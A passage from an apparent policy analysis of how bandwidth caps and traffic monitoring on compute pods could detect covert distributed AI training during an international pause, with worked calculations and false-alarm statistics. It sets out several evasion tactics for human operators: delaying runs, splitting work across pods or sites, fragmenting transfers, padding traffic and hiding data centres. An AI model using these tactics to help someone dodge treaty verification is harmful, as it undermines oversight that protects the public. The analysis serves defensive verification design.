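The results become less certain as the runs get larger. Rahman based the main penalties on experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest run he could compare with, used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ operations. It led him to raise the simulation's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold, so his earlier version had overestimated how much data training needs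 to send. Other assumptions may favor the operator too much, such as an unlimited supply of good training text. Splitting each copy among eight nodes could also compound the errors from compressed activations, and his more cautious figures for those errors cut the useful computation at 2,000 nodes by about half.

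## Whether more time or more sites can hide the total

A bandwidth cap limits how fast bytes leave a pod, so an operator can still send many bytes by taking longer. The operator can also divide the work among more pods, each with its own cap. Whether either approach helps depends on how the verifier counts. The web research offers little guidance on this because its totals describe single page loads, which finish within seconds.

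*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) contrasts training with inference, in which a single job involves only a few racks for seconds to minutes. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for multiple months. But a serving cluster answers requests continuously for as long as it has customers, so its traffic can last as many months as a training run's. Duration alone therefore can't distinguish training from serving. The verifier has to choose a window, such as an hour or a month, and check whether the volume stays high across successive windows.

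### Counting synchronizations

On the web, a burst often corresponded to one part of a page. In training, it corresponds to a synchronization, and the number of synchronizations follows from the plan of the run. Suppose the run uses D tokens, all the pods together process G tokens per step, and they synchronize every H steps. The run then needs D ÷ (G × H) exchanges. If the model has N parameters and a pod sends b bytes for each, the pod's total over the whole run is

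V = N × b × D ÷ (G × H).

Take a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 8.1 trillion tokens. With 16 million tokens per step, the run takes about 506,000 steps. At 6.2 seconds each, 128 pods of 128 chips would finish in 36 days if nothing slowed them down. The last column shows how long the run would take if each pod could send only 2 GB per hour and spent all of it on training:

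| Method | Exchanges | Sent by each pod | Shortest run at 2 GB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step | 506,000 | 410,000 TB | 23,000 years |
| Every 100 steps | 5,060 | 4,100 TB | 230 years |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 5,060 | 41 TB | 2.3 years |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 1,010 | 8.2 TB | 170 days |

These figures don't account for any loss of quality, and nobody has shown that the method in the last row works for a model of this size. They do show that the answer depends heavily on the method, since the same hourly limit makes ordinary training impossible but only slows the most economical version.

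### Why a lower rate means a longer or smaller run

Once the operator has chosen a method, the total number of bytes the pods send is fixed. That total equals rate × time × number of links, so halving the rate with the same number of links doubles the time. BuFLO had the same problem on the web. It sent pages at a slow, constant rate, so the time a page took revealed its size.

The operator could train a smaller model instead. Training a dense model takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, so the formula for one pod becomes

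V = C × b ÷ (6 × G × H).

For a given method, the number of bytes each pod sends is proportional to the total computation in the run. A limit on bytes over a year therefore also limits the amount of training in that year. An operator can cut the traffic to a quarter by halving the size of the model and training it on half as many tokens.

The number of pods does not appear in the formula because every pod has to send an update for the whole model at every exchange, however many pods there are. In the third row of the table, the 128 pods would compute for 36 days and spend most of the other 2.2 years waiting. Six pods could finish the same run in about the same time. More pods would help only if the operator also raised G, the number of tokens per step, and larger batches bring diminishing returns.

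### When the operator can afford to wait

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list longer training as a weakness of bandwidth limits but do not consider it a major one, because a reasonable limit would slow training prohibitively, perhaps by a factor of 100. At that rate, the 36-day run would take about ten years.

If training methods keep improving at the estimated rate of three times a year, an operator facing a ten-year run could finish in around three years by delaying the start. After a little over two years, the run would need only about a tenth of the computation and would take about 11 months. This assumes that new methods reduce traffic as much as computation and that research continues at the same pace under the agreement, though the agreement might slow it.

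Taking three years over a secret training run would defeat the purpose of cheating if the operator wanted an advantage in a crisis, or if rivals were free to keep training. But if every other party has stopped training, the leading models do not improve, and a slow secret run can still overtake them. A cap is therefore least effective against a patient operator under a long-lasting agreement.

Delay also helps the verifier. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a year of delay could be enough. The first measures might take about a year to put in place, so a year into the agreement governments would have had two years to develop verification and might be able to build stronger security into the chips themselves. The post makes an exception for an agreement that begins while powerful AI is rapidly inventing new algorithms, because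 bandwidth limits would not necessarily slow research then.

A long run also gives insiders more time to report it. If the chance of exposure were, for illustration, 1% a month, a 36-day run would have about a 1% chance of being exposed and a 28-month run about 25%. The risk grows with time whatever the monthly rate.

### How the July 2026 experiment counted

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so each five-minute average combined about 20 readings. Its two alerts, for more than 1 MB per second and for more than 2 GB in an hour, differ in strictness.

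A steady 1 MB per second comes to 3.6 GB per hour, so a job that stayed just under the first alert's threshold would set off the second alert after about 33 minutes. To avoid the second alert, the job would have to average less than about 556 KB per second over a full hour.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trust the hourly total more than momentary rates, which are noisy and easy to miss. A transfer between servers may last only a few milliseconds and fall between two readings, but a running total includes its bytes whenever they cross the link. A faster monitor would help, but they think that synchronizing readings to the millisecond would probably be a separate project. A hard cap avoids the problem because the equipment that enforces it does not use the readings.

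Monitoring on a working cluster has similar limits. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a system used to develop language models, reports network readings taken every 60 seconds and warns that they smooth out the bursts within each training step and may underestimate peak demand. One-minute averages therefore give a good estimate of total volume but reveal little about the timing of those bursts.

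The thresholds need more work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose them from the results of their small experiment and by looking at the graphs. They estimate that a busy pod serving DeepSeek-R1 has traffic of 1.4 MB per second, or about 5 GB per hour, which would set off both alerts. They propose that an operator with unusual needs could negotiate a different limit, and they would prefer a way to calculate limits without first running every kind of workload.

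### Allowing for model loading

An honest operator also sets off the alerts when loading a model. At 2 GB per hour, the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would use up 17 days of allowance.

One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's remedies is to count traffic over a longer window, but this solves the problem only by letting the operator send more data at once. Over 30 days, 2 GB per hour adds up to 1.44 TB, which is enough to load the model once and still send 630 GB. With 100-fold compression, that remainder would cover about 78 exchanges. An operator could also move a training job from pod to pod and use each pod's monthly allowance in turn, so a monthly total would need a daily or hourly limit as well.

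The number of bursts is useful if the verifier adopts the periodic high-speed openings that Scher and Thiergart suggest, for instance every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, loading the model takes about 16 seconds. A connection left open for an hour could carry 180 TB, more than four times what a pod would send in the whole compressed run from the table. But the operator can't save up exchanges and send them at once, because each one depends on the training that came before it.

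If the connection opens just long enough for one exchange, the pods have to train alone for 48 hours, or about 27,900 steps, between exchanges. The main test of DiLoCo used 500 steps. The 36-day run would include only about 18 exchanges, and the copies would probably drift too far apart to combine well. The verifier should therefore limit each opening by bytes instead of by time, and limit how often openings occur. Because loading a model sends data in only one direction, the verifier could also keep the outgoing limit in place throughout.

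An operator can avoid bursts by sending the model in fragments, but the fragments count toward the hourly total. A limit on total volume and a limit on the number of large transfers each catch transfers that the other misses.

### One customer with many pods

The idea of recognizing training by its size comes from cloud computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that the simplest way for a provider to classify a customer's work might be to look at the type and number of chips the customer can use. Since only very large jobs matter, the provider could ignore most smaller ones.

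A developer can respond by splitting a run across several providers and keeping each part below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting such split workloads as an unsolved problem.

Scher and Thiergart argue that the problem is worse between states. A state that controls its data centers is effectively one customer, unlike the many customers with different aims who use a cloud provider. It can break a large job into innocent-looking pieces and run them at the same time or one after another. They imagine a state replacing one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000, and think it would accept the change even if the run became 30% more expensive.

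Reassembling the pieces from traffic counts would be difficult. In *SAKURAONE*, the switches combined the counts for all the traffic in a pod, so the researchers could not separate them by job. A second job on six servers inflated the figures for one training run. Another run used two pods, but the researchers had counts from only one.

With a cap on every pod, the verifier doesn't need to recognize the whole run. Scher and Thiergart distinguish between showing that chips did a particular permitted job and showing that they could not have taken part in a large one. The first depends on honest and complete records, while the second depends only on the connection, because a pod that cannot exchange updates fast enough can't be an efficient part of a larger parallel run, whatever the operator claims. Dividing the run among more pods doesn't weaken this argument, because each pod still has to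 send V bytes.

The verifier can also find small excesses by combining counts from many pods. Suppose honest pods send 300 MB per hour on average, with a standard deviation of 100 MB. One pod that sends 350 MB is unremarkable, but if 100 pods vary independently, their average should stay within about 10 MB of 300 MB most of the time, and an average of 350 MB would be very unusual. In practice, demand rises and falls for many pods at once, so the test would be weaker. It would also fail if the operator had padded its traffic from the start.

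None of this applies to pods the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking known sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use would reveal hidden sites. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. They recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead.

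*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more optimistic about finding very small sites. It estimates that the memory limit Rahman recommends would force an evader to use five times as many nodes and would nearly double the cost of a frontier-scale run. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of nodes, and any of them could report the run. Inspecting one node might also lead inspectors to the others, even if the operator added misleading traffic. The two assessments concern different cases, since a state with 20 well-guarded sites has far fewer people to keep quiet than one with tens of thousands of nodes.

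### False alarms over thousands of pods

Watching more pods also produces more false alarms. If a verifier checks M pods w times a day and each check of an honest pod has a probability α of raising a false alarm, the expected number per day is

M × w × α.

With 5,000 pods checked hourly, the verifier makes 120,000 checks a day. An error rate of one in a thousand would produce 120 false alarms daily. Even at one in a million, the chance of at least one false alarm each day would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^120,000, or about 11%. To average only one false alarm a month, the verifier would need an error rate of about one in 3.6 million.

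The wide gap between serving and standard training could make a false-alarm rate as low as one in 3.6 million possible, but demonstrating it takes a lot of data. When n independent checks produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming the rate would therefore take about 10.8 million pod-hours without a false alarm, or 5,000 honestly operated pods running for 90 days.

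Existing tests are much smaller. Rahman and Tajdari used 40 different serving workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. If their classifier had made no mistakes on those 59, it could still have been wrong about 5% of other permitted workloads. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested three serving jobs.

A verifier who sets a traffic limit from a month of honest serving should test it on a different month. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar test of a rule for finding brief signs of training in recordings that otherwise looked like inference. The researchers first set the rule's threshold so that it produced no additional false alarms on their recordings of inference and non-AI work. They point out that this guaranteed a clean record on those recordings, so they then set the threshold on some of the recordings and measured false alarms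 on the rest.

Many false alarms would also share a cause. If an operator updated its software and reloaded the model on all 5,000 pods, the verifier could receive 5,000 alerts within an hour. If the verifier treated each alert as separate evidence, an ordinary update would look like a large violation. Advance notice of such updates would help, as long as the outgoing limit still applied.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether an excess continues. If false alarms in hourly checks were independent and occurred once in a thousand checks, three in a row would occur once in a billion, or about once every 23 years across 5,000 pods. Real errors are more likely to come in groups, because a fault or a surge in demand can last all day. But few ordinary faults would last a week, while a training run has to keep sending updates for weeks or years. A week is less than 1% of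 the 2.3-year run in the table, so the verifier could wait that long before acting. A fast run leaves less time to wait, but it also has to exceed the limit by more. With a hard cap, an honest pod that reached the limit would usually just slow down for a while, and nobody would need to investigate it.
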